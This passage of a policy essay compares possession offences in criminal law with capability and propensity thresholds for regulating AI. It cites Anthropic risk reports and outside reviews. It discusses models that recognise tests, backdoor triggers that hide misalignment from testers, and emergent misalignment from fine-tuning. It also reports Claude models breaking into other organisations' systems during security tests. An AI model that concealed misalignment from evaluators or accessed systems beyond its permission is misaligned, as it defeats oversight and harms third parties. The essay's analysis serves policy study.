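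The Hawaii Revised Statutes section *Voluntary act includes possession* treats possession as a voluntary act if the defendant knowingly obtained the thing, or knew he controlled it for long enough to have got rid of it. According to the official commentary, the section is needed because possession in itself is neither a bodily movement nor an omission. Yaffe disagrees because he thinks possession partly consists of an omission.

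Even if Yaffe is right, a particular possession offence may still be unfair. He argues that possession is the kind of thing for which the law may punish people. His argument does not address Ashworth's complaint that many of the people punished are not at fault, or Dubber's that the police use the offences to get rid of people they consider undesirable.

The remaining disagreement is about when someone has a duty to give up an object. An omission is wrong only if there was a duty to act, and nobody has a duty to throw away a kitchen knife. Ashworth accepts that the law can require a positive act if it is not too demanding and another person's vital interests are at stake. That would surely cover handing in a vial of nerve agent. Cases in between, such as the pistol in the drawer, are harder, and the theory of omissions doesn't settle them. A purpose requirement removes the need to decide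 how dangerous an ordinary object is, because a man who plans to stab his neighbour plainly ought to give up either the plan or the knife.

### Does it punish thought?

If two neighbours each keep a carving knife in a kitchen drawer, and one intends to stab his brother-in-law with his, only that neighbour will be committing a crime once the new offence in section 139AB of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* is in force. The only difference between them is his intent.

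Requiring the knife as well as the intention does little to separate the offence from the thought, because almost every household has a kitchen knife. The usual reply, that the intention isn't enough without the object, is a good one when the object is rare. Very few people own detonators, so most of those who daydream about bombs fall outside the explosives offences. Prosecutors will need messages or a diary to prove the intention, but this doesn't help much, because these are evidence of the offence and not part of it. Under the wording of the section, someone with the knife and the intention is guilty even if he has told nobody.

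The objection is therefore stronger against some offences than others. Holding cannabis is already a crime in England, and an intention to supply it only makes the crime more serious. But whether the owner of the knife in the drawer is guilty depends entirely on intention. This is a defect, and it is worst where the purpose requirement is most needed, because the more ordinary the object, the more the offence depends on what its owner is thinking.

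A drafter can reduce the problem by requiring conduct that points to the purpose. The *Model Penal Code* does so for attempted crimes. Possessing materials can count as a substantial step towards a crime if they are specially designed for it, if they have no lawful use in the circumstances, or if the person has them near the intended scene for no lawful purpose. Even then, the conduct must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. The carving knife would not qualify while it was in the drawer, but it probably would if the person had it in a bag outside the brother-in-law's house.

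Few people would claim freedom of thought for an AI model, so a regulator could restrict a model because of a tendency that has never caused harm. The regulator would still need outward evidence of that tendency. If a model sometimes writes out plans for a break-in while working through a problem, but never carries one out in thousands of tests, the plans are weak evidence of a propensity to break in.

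### Capable models have good uses

Dubber complains that possession law treats people the way environmental rules treat hazardous waste. That complaint has little force when the law restricts an AI model, because a model is a product. Ashworth's concern about convicting people who are not at fault also has little force, at least where the rule only keeps a model off the market and nobody goes to prison. The argument about the 9,950 harmless knife carriers does apply to AI, because a ban on a capability also stops everyone who would have used it well.

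Computer security is the clearest example. Anthropic (2026) says in its *Public Benefit Report* that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. A red line at the ability to find serious flaws would have prohibited that work. The company also says that Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target. Designing them is an early step in drug design that usually takes a specialist weeks or months. Both claims come from the company that sells the model. Attackers can also exploit the flaws it finds until someone repairs them.

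A model can also cross a capability threshold without posing much danger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to extensive non-public data when it studied Anthropic's claims about the automation of AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If crossing it had meant a ban, Anthropic might have had to give up models that METR considered low-risk. Low risk doesn't prove a harmless propensity, though, since safeguards and limited ability also reduce risk.

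### Anthropic's argument from the absence of harmful goals

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run and the company's first report of this kind. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models deployed in summer 2025 would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the aims a model's developers intended. No decision depended on the conclusion at the time. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Claude Opus 4 was below the level of research ability at which company policy would require such a report.

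A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, came closer to that level. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model, published in February 2026, claimed that experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. It also claimed that tests found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, although they found limited misalignment in particular contexts, and that the model was unable to undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

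The third claim matters most for a combined line because it uses a lack of capability to support a finding about propensity. Testers could trust the model's good behaviour partly because the model couldn't fake it well. That reason for trust weakens as models become more capable. Drug cases don't have this problem, because having more cannabis doesn't make a defendant better at concealing what it is for.

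Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, sets out a longer argument:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may have gone undetected, but its expected harm is low.
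5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from undetected pervasive misalignment.
6. The company has considered the right threats, and the risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Step 3 corresponds to showing that the defendant had no harmful purpose, and the argument relies on it most where the safeguards in step 5 are weakest. Anthropic supports it with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it tried to train misaligned ones, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each kind on its own makes pervasive misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are supposed to make it very unlikely.

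Judge McFarland combined evidence in a similar way in the Belfast explosives case, where an innocent explanation for the receipt would not have explained the DNA. Anthropic's four kinds of evidence are less independent of one another. If its tests can't detect a well-hidden harmful goal, they may also have missed one in the earlier models, so the company's good experience with those models would be weak evidence.

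How much a clean test result lowers the probability of misalignment depends on how reliably the tests detect it, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden misalignment, and that testing would detect it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result reduces the chance to about 2%. If the model can recognise many of the tests, and testing detects the misalignment only 20% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to about 8%. Anthropic concedes that it may be underestimating the problem of models recognising tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to the company, this problem could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment.

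### What outside reviewers made of it

In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, because its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned how reliable the assessment was. It also said that current assessments aren't critical, because models at Mythos's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. If so, the low-risk finding rests mainly on what the model can't do, and the evidence about its goals hasn't yet been seriously tested.

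Timing was another weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic allowed 24 hours for an alignment review before wider internal use, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute wants developers to rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. On this view, a finding about a model's propensity needs to be renewed regularly.

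METR has been more favourable, though its access has varied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, with some places where further analysis would have helped. METR checked the August misalignment argument less thoroughly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), writes that METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. That agreement has some value, but the reviewers had read only Anthropic's account of the evidence.

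Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The test instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

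Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complaining that the company told Congress the break-ins were best explained by the configuration error and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter. Its original explanation resembles a defence of honest mistake, which would matter under a purpose requirement, just as a man who takes someone else's umbrella believing it is his own is not a thief. But the models' instructions to treat the organisations as practice targets did not make those organisations any less exposed. These incidents might not cross a combined line that counted only harmful goals, but they would at least be evidence against the model if the line counted how often a model enters systems without checking that it has permission.

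## The case for prohibiting the means whatever the purpose

People who want a red line to depend on capability alone can point to the Claude break-ins, which put other organisations at risk whether or not the models had harmful goals. They also argue that a harmful purpose often can't be proved until somebody acts on it, which is too late if the damage is enormous and permanent. Legislatures have accepted this reasoning for a few objects, most clearly in the American law on dangerous germs.

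### A mail order for plague

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist and a lieutenant in the neo-Nazi organisation Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by post. *Biological Terrorism* (2001) recounts that he had no licence, so he used the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist, and the supplier sent freeze-dried plague to his home. The next day, a worried technician at the supplier alerted the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency. Harris said he was working against "Iraqi rats carrying 'supergerms'". A search turned up three vials of pathogens in his car, and weapons and explosives in his home.

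It would have been hard to prove that he meant to use the plague as a weapon. His politics and explosives suggested that he might, but he was also writing a survival manual and claimed to be developing an antidote. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud over the order and received 18 months' probation. "I am absolutely of no harm to anyone," he told the judge, according to the Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. He may have been telling the truth, but if he wasn't, there might have been no good evidence of his intent until an outbreak.

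The amount someone holds is also weaker evidence of purpose with germs than with drugs. A court can infer dealing from a large bag of cannabis, but a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might each start with one vial of the same germ. *Biological Terrorism* points out that a single vial is enough to start making a weapon, because the contents can multiply.

The size of the possible harm matters even more. Suppose, using invented figures, that one private holder in 10,000 would ever release the germs, and that a release would do $100 billion of damage. Each holder then represents an expected loss of $10 million. Even if investigators could identify nine out of ten attackers in advance, the expected loss would be $1 million per holder, far more than the value to a hobbyist of keeping a vial of plague. With harms this large, a purpose test has to be extremely reliable to work better than a ban.

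According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, Congress required rules on transferring dangerous germs after Harris's order. It extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001, which made 22 people ill and killed five. Under 18 U.S.C. § 175b(c) (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), anyone who knowingly has a "select agent", meaning a germ or toxin on a federal list, without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. The offence has no purpose element and, unlike § 175(b), no exception for peaceful purposes, so even a sincere wish to cure plague would be no defence.

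The law treats smallpox even more strictly. Under § 175c, knowingly possessing the virus carries at least 25 years in prison, unless the holder acts under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Congress explained in findings printed after the section in the U.S. Code that no private person or company has a legitimate reason to hold the virus without government authorisation, and that unauthorised possession will "markedly increase the chances" that terrorists or rogue states obtain it. The second reason applies even to a collector who means no harm, because someone else could steal the virus.

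### Sparing the people who need the germs

Researchers need anthrax to develop vaccines, so a complete ban would also do harm. Licensing avoids most of that harm. A laboratory registers with the Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects it, sometimes without warning. Everyone who will handle the germs must first pass an FBI security check. In 2024, the program had 230 registered organisations, more than a third of them academic. It carried out 196 inspections and received no reports of theft.

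Purpose still matters in this system. One of its fundamental aims, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* (2013), is to keep pathogens from "individuals who might intend to misuse them". But the law doesn't require proof of what an applicant intends. It excludes people by status, including fugitives, unlawful drug users and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. These categories are crude substitutes for intent, but officials can check them before granting access. The programme had 8,902 active individual assessments in 2024 and denied access to 18 people. We can't tell from those figures whether any of the 18 was dangerous.

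Licensing doesn't stop a trusted insider from misusing the material. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job involved anthrax, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before he could be tried. Registration would not have excluded him, so the United States still needs the purpose offence in § 175(a) alongside its licensing rules.

The rules can also catch people who are almost certainly harmless. Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept two vials of anthrax-infected animal tissue when his professor told him to clear out a freezer. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003) reports that prosecutors charged him with "unjustified possession of a select agent", and that some scientists moved to other research for fear of similar penalties. The wording suggests he was charged under the justification test in § 175(b) rather than the registration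 offence, but the problem is the same. A spokesperson for the prosecutors defended the charge in Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* by saying that Foral had never done research with anthrax and "had no plans to do so". If the offence had required a harmful purpose, his lack of plans would have been a defence. He accepted a deal that included community service and a letter about his "illegal activities" in his military training file.

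A list can also fail by leaving out something dangerous. In 2017, police found ricin in the car of William Christopher Gibbs, who had gone to hospital in Georgia after getting it on himself. Prosecutors charged him under § 175b(c), but a judge dismissed the case because ricin was not legally a select agent. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) explains that officials had rearranged their regulations in 2005, but the statute still cited the old section numbers. Congress did not correct the mistake until 2019. A rule that ignores purpose depends entirely on listing the right things, and a regulator listing dangerous AI capabilities would have much less settled science to rely on than one listing toxins.

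### Stolen weights and other people's purposes

Smallpox in a collector's freezer is dangerous partly because someone other than the collector may use it, and the same is true of an AI model and its developer. Someone who steals the model's weights gets its capability and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Evidence that the model behaved well for its developer would then offer little reassurance. Police can seize and destroy a vial, but once somebody has copied the weights, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. A developer that publishes its weights chooses to give up control over who can use and retrain the model.

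Whether somebody gets hurt depends only partly on a model's own propensity, because users bring their own purposes even if the weights never leave the developer. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and one in a million wants help with a biological weapon. If the model refuses 99% of such requests and each of those 100 people tries 50 times, about 40 of them will get at least one answer, assuming that the attempts are independent. Getting an answer is still far from having a weapon, and a company can close the accounts of people who keep asking. But a model with that refusal rate would look well behaved in most tests.

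These arguments are weaker if the same means are freely available elsewhere. *Biological Terrorism* accepts extra rules for laboratories if they make it harder for terrorists to get germs, but doubts the value of such rules if terrorists don't need the laboratories. Similarly, guarding one company's weights achieves little once a model with nearly the same abilities is free to download, so a capability threshold is most useful for the first few models to cross it.

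### Propensities that change with a little training

Further training can also make a finding about a model's propensity out of date, even when that training seems unrelated to the propensity. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 requests for code. Each request was paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it.

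Betley and colleagues then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When they changed the examples so that the user wanted the flawed code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code had the same kind of flaws, so the apparent reason for writing it made the difference.

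Another version of the model was trained to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular trigger. It gave misaligned answers on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would probably have passed the model as safe.

Other researchers have since found the effect with different training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and found the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour. Propensity is therefore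 easy to change in either direction, which helps both developers who want to repair a model and thieves who want to corrupt one.

The 20% figure comes from hand-picked questions, and on a broader set that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect was weaker in some other models. Most of the evidence is what the models wrote in reply to questions, and a model that writes about enslaving humanity would not necessarily try to do it. The researchers also chose bad training data, so the results don't show that a model turns hostile by itself. They support the narrower claim that a test of propensity applies to the version tested, and its result may no longer hold after the next round of training.

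In one sense, capability changes more slowly than propensity, because teaching a model to design pathogens surely takes more than 6,000 snippets of bad code. But better tools and instructions can make a model more capable without any retraining, so a capability test also needs repeating.

### From risk thresholds to tripwires

Part of the case for capability thresholds in AI policy has been about what people can measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares them with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. A risk threshold might require that a model add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. American aviation has a risk threshold under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion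 flight hours.

Koessler and her co-authors considered risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, but thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They advised using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This is a much more modest position than saying that purpose is irrelevant. The likelihood of harm depends partly on what a model is inclined to do, so a good risk estimate would include propensity. Koessler and her co-authors would give risk estimates more weight as the estimates improved.

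Six months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to work out which capabilities should count. He was writing about "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary. He proposed six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
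- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically improving such a state's cyber operations
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself.

Karnofsky wanted tripwires only for capabilities with a realistic possibility of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion, even after society had started to respond. Fraud might fail that test because banks could improve their defences after the first wave, whereas society would have no comparable chance to learn from a first engineered pandemic. He also recognised that capability can be hard to establish. If a model passed the hardest practical test, such as guiding an amateur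 through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon, he thought developers should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous capability.

He offered the list as a sketch when only three leading developers had published detailed frameworks of this kind. Since then, Claude has discovered software flaws, and METR has said that Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated AI research. As a result, at least two of the tripwires now raise practical questions.

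### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) also examined automated research in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewing 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

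Some participants objected that a line precise enough to test no longer matches the danger it is meant to represent. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried about timing, since a line drawn too early blocks useful work and one drawn too late is useless. One former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reporting of progress in automating research, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds.

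None of these three objections is that a red line should wait for evidence of harmful propensity. Adding propensity would make verification harder, because an inspector would have to establish both capability and propensity. The interviews also suggest that it would be a mistake to apply a capability threshold only when a company releases a model. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding or research for their own use. Thieves could still steal those systems even though the public would not see them.

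The study shows the range of opinion better than it shows how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found through personal recommendations, and 25 agreed to take part. They also used an AI system, Claude, to classify each participant's position on red lines.

### Harmless and useful models

The main objection to a capability-only line is that it would rule out harmless and useful models, such as those that helped defenders find software flaws. The usual reply is that crossing a threshold need not mean a ban. Koessler and colleagues treat crossing one as a trigger for additional safety measures, and Karnofsky's commitments work the same way. A developer could keep a model with dangerous biological knowledge if it secured the weights and kept ordinary users from extracting the dangerous parts. Vetted vaccine researchers could have fuller access, much as registered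 laboratories can have anthrax.

This answers most of the objection, but safeguards cost money, block some legitimate requests and delay useful products. Foral's case also shows what can happen to a harmless person who gets the paperwork wrong. The reply assumes, too, that the safeguards exist. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an unsolved problem. If a developer crosses the threshold before it has a solution, the commitment is meaningful only if the developer actually delays.

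Karnofsky's examples of demanding protections include a strong plan for avoiding, detecting or countering AI models that seek power against their developers' wishes. A developer would therefore need some evidence about its model's propensities, but only after the model's capability had triggered the requirement. Evidence of good behaviour could help to justify using the model, but not leaving its weights unprotected.

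A complete ban is easier to defend for a capability that, like the smallpox virus, has no legitimate private use and could cause harm that no safeguard would reduce enough. There may be few such capabilities. The knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a vaccine against it, and a model with that knowledge may also do routine office work. Congress could ban the smallpox virus without banning the rest of microbiology, but an AI developer can't always remove one ability from a model and leave the others intact. Where the developer can't, banning the ability means banning the whole model.

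## The case for presuming the purpose from the means

If a developer can't remove a dangerous ability from a useful model, regulators could let the developer show that the model is safe instead of banning it. Some drug laws work in a similar way. The prosecution proves that a defendant had a certain quantity of a drug, the court presumes that he meant to supply it, and he avoids the more serious conviction if he can rebut the presumption. Supporters of this approach think the law should take purpose into account, but that purpose is too hard to prove without a presumption. Whether the compromise is fair depends on where legislators set the quantity and how much the defendant must prove.

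### How deemed supply works

Eight of Australia's nine legal systems, all except Queensland's, have a presumption of this kind, called deemed supply. *Deemed Supply in Australian Drug Trafficking Laws* (Hughes, Cowdery and Ritter) describes three ways prosecutors can establish supply. They can show that the defendant sold or gave away a drug, show that he possessed it for that purpose, using evidence such as scales and records, or rely on the quantity alone.

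In New South Wales, the third route comes from section 29 of the *Drug Misuse and Trafficking Act 1985*. If someone possesses at least the "traffickable quantity" of a drug, the court must treat him as possessing it for supply unless he proves that he had it for some other purpose or obtained it on a doctor's prescription.

The traffickable quantity of MDMA, the drug in ecstasy pills, is 0.75 g, measured by the weight of the whole pill, including fillers. *Evaluating Australian drug trafficking thresholds* (Hughes, Ritter and colleagues, 2014) puts the average pill at 0.29 g, so three pills weigh 0.87 g. A man who buys two faces a maximum of two years for simple possession, unless prosecutors can prove that he meant to supply them. If he buys three, the court presumes that he meant to supply them, and the maximum rises to 15 years. To rebut this, he has to prove that he wasn't even going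 to give any to a friend, because a gift counts as supply.

### Why legislators wanted it

A national committee on drugs recommended deemed supply in 1969, and Australian legislatures began to adopt it in 1970. That year Harry Jago, the health minister of New South Wales, told the state parliament that police were catching known pedlars with drugs but could charge them only with possession, because they couldn't prove that the drugs were for sale. He admitted that the new rule reversed the burden of proof, but defended it by calling drug peddling "a desperate situation demanding desperate measures".

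In the 1990s, most members of a committee drafting a model criminal code for the Australian states at first recommended dropping the presumption. Police and prosecutors protested almost unanimously that they needed it, so the committee kept it. But the committee observed that the presumption is least useful against major dealers, whose purpose is usually obvious from the large quantities and the circumstances. The presumption makes the most difference in marginal cases, where mistakes are also most likely.

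Jago's argument about evidence applies at least as well to AI. A regulator may be able to show that a model can write attack code, but not what the model would do with that ability when nobody was watching. But a rule that helps regulators in doubtful cases will also catch harmless models, and the Australian figures suggest how often such mistakes can happen.

### How much drug users hold

Hughes, Ritter and colleagues (2014), in *Australian threshold quantities for ‘drug trafficking’*, compared the thresholds in six states with what drug users said they took and bought. They used surveys of 868 people who regularly inject drugs and 693 regular ecstasy users, and a household survey of more than 26,000 people. Their analysis of purchases excluded anyone who had dealt for cash profit in the previous month, more than a quarter of each group of regular users.

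Typical amounts were mostly below the thresholds. Heroin users took a median of 0.2 to 0.3 g in a session, and the lowest heroin threshold was 2 g. Regular ecstasy users took a median of 0.58 to 0.73 g, or about two pills, which is just under the threshold in New South Wales. The largest amounts were often well over it, as the table shows.

| State | Heroin: threshold (g) | Heroin: most used in one session (g) | Heroin: largest purchase (g) | MDMA: threshold (g) | MDMA: most used in one session (g) | MDMA: largest purchase (g) |
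|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 6.7 | 14.5 |
| Victoria | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 58.0 |
| Queensland | 10.8 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 29.0 |
| South Australia | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 29.0 |
| Western Australia | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 29.0 |
| Tasmania | 25.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 29.0 |

Queensland sets its thresholds by the weight of pure drug, so the researchers converted them to street weight. Exceeding a threshold there raises the maximum sentence but doesn't create a presumption of supply.

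The largest purchase in each state describes only one person, so the share of users over the threshold matters more. In New South Wales, 57% of regular ecstasy users had exceeded the threshold quantity in their most recent purchase. The figure was 31% in South Australia, 19% in Western Australia and between 3% and 6.5% in the other states. Ecstasy users often stockpile pills. Heroin users were at much less risk of reaching the threshold. Even in a heavy session, only 11.3% of regular heroin users in Victoria did so, and fewer did in New South Wales and Western Australia. No cannabis user in the surveys consumed more than the threshold, and the only purchase above it was of 454 g in South Australia, where the limit is 250 g.

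These figures probably overstate the number of innocent people at risk. The researchers excluded people who dealt for profit but not those who shared drugs with friends, though the law also treats sharing as supply. Somebody who bought 29 g of ecstasy, or about 100 pills, may well have planned to share them. Some samples were also small, such as the 42 people who provided the ecstasy purchase figures for New South Wales. Still, a threshold of three pills is hard to defend when regular users typically take two in a session.

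Hughes and colleagues suggested two reforms. One was to abolish deemed supply, so that prosecutors would need evidence such as scales, multiple bags or telephone records. The other was to keep it but raise each threshold above the largest amount people hold for their own use. They gave 29 g of MDMA as an example and admitted that politicians might not accept it. A threshold of 100 pills would protect nearly all users, though not the Victorian who bought 200. But with thresholds that high, the presumption would apply mainly to people whose quantities were already strong evidence of dealing.

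In 1988, New South Wales revised its threshold quantities for more than 100 substances after minor cases began to fill the higher courts and police experts said the law was catching users. It raised the threshold for heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine from 2 g to 3 g. Anyone setting capability thresholds for AI should expect to make similar corrections, with much less evidence about ordinary use.

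### Mistakes in applying it

A defendant can rebut the presumption only if he knows that he is allowed to. In *R v Masri* (2005), the defendant told his lawyer throughout that his 13.2 g of MDMA was for his own use. The lawyer advised him that this made no difference, so Masri pleaded guilty to supply and was sentenced to a year and nine months in prison. In *Price v Davies* (2001), a man who grew 47 cannabis plants to relieve the pain of a spinal injury was given similar advice and sentenced to 18 months. He learned that the advice was wrong only after going to prison. Hughes and colleagues describe both cases as miscarriages of justice. Bad legal advice was partly to blame, but under an ordinary purpose requirement the prosecution would have had to prove an intention to supply.

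Courts have also had to limit when the presumption applies. In *Krakouer v The Queen* (1998), the defendant had tried to obtain 5.3 kg of methamphetamine. The trial judge said the jury could presume an intention to supply, since the presumption would have applied if he had succeeded. The High Court, Australia's highest court, rejected this because the statute applied the presumption only to people who possessed a drug.

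In *Momcilovic v The Queen* (2011), police had found methylamphetamine in a flat that Momcilovic owned and shared with her partner. Victorian law presumed that she possessed any drugs on her premises and treated possession of that quantity as evidence of trafficking. She and her partner both testified that she hadn't known about the drugs. She was convicted because she couldn't prove her ignorance, but the High Court set the conviction aside, holding that prosecutors couldn't combine the two presumptions.

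An AI regulator could make the same mistake by presuming that a model can design pathogens because the developer hasn't ruled it out, and then presuming from this unproven capability that the model would help someone misuse it. A rule that presumes purpose from means needs good evidence of the means. Karnofsky advises developers to assume a model has a dangerous capability after it passes a sufficiently hard practical test, which is safer because it at least starts from a test result.

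### Places that gave it up

Queensland adopted deemed supply in 1971, over objections that it reversed a basic principle of British justice. One opposition member argued that the real problem was a shortage of police. The government proposed to keep the rule when it rewrote the state's drug laws in 1985, but the bar association, the law society and a civil liberties group attacked the bill. The Act passed in 1986 omitted the rule. Hughes and colleagues had difficulty tracing the exact reasons because many of the submissions are not public. Queensland shows that a state can prosecute dealers without the presumption, but the researchers don't compare conviction rates, so their study doesn't show whether more dealers escape conviction without it.

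Italy introduced deemed supply in 1990. The number of users in prison rose sharply, and voters abolished the rule in a 1993 referendum. Parliament brought it back in 2006 with a higher threshold. Hughes and colleagues cite research linking the 2006 law to a further rise in imprisonment, mostly of minor offenders.

Britain passed a presumption of intent to supply drugs but never used it. Under section 2 of the *Drugs Act 2005*, the court "must assume" that a defendant who had at least a prescribed amount of a drug intended to supply it, unless there was enough evidence to raise the possibility that he did not. If there was, the prosecution would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, according to the Act's explanatory notes. Defendants would have had only an evidential burden, which is much lighter than the burden in New South Wales.

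The government still had to decide on the amounts, and it consulted on them from November 2005 to March 2006. The Home Office's *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Drugs Act 2005* (2010) lists the objections:

- People might think that possessing less than the prescribed amount was legal.
- Police might neglect cases below the line, even when there was other evidence of dealing.
- Dealers would carry less to stay under it.
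- Defendants would often be able to raise enough evidence to displace the presumption.
- In only a few cases was the quantity the sole evidence of dealing.

The police chiefs' association then said that policing would not suffer without thresholds. The government dropped the plan, and Parliament's repeal of the section took effect on 12 January 2010. If British police could manage without the presumption, the argument that it was necessary looks weak, at least where investigators can look for other evidence.

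In *On the threshold*, Walsh (2008) agreed that presuming intent from quantity was a problem but thought the government had given up too much. She argued that thresholds could have helped divert people caught with smaller amounts away from prosecution. An AI regulator could similarly set a capability threshold below which developers don't need to prove anything. The objection about dealers would still apply, though, because a developer might keep a model just under the threshold and sell the missing ability as a separate tool.

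### How courts test a presumption

The best-known challenge to a presumption of supply is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). According to LawNow, when police approached David Oakes in London, Ontario, in 1981, he had eight one-gram vials of hashish oil, worth $150, and $619.45 in cash. Under section 8 of the *Narcotic Control Act*, once the prosecution had proved possession of any amount, the court presumed that he had the drug for trafficking unless he proved otherwise.

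The Supreme Court struck the section down. It held that requiring a defendant to disprove an important element of the offence, on the balance of probabilities, violated his right to be presumed innocent. It then considered whether the government could justify the violation. The court accepted that fighting drug trafficking was an important enough aim, but found that the presumption wasn't rationally connected to it, because it thought it irrational to infer an intention to traffic from a very small amount. A quantity threshold like the Australian ones might meet that objection, but it would still violate the presumption of innocence, because the defendant could be convicted even if the court had a reasonable doubt about his guilt.

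American courts have asked how often the presumed fact is true. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a legal presumption that anyone who possessed marijuana knew it had been imported illegally. Its test, in a passage from *Oakes* reproduced by Alexi, was whether one could say "with substantial assurance" that the presumed fact was more likely than not to follow from the proved one. A year later, in *Turner v. United States*, the court allowed a similar presumption for heroin, because virtually all heroin in the country was smuggled, but rejected it for cocaine, because people could steal cocaine from substantial legal supplies.

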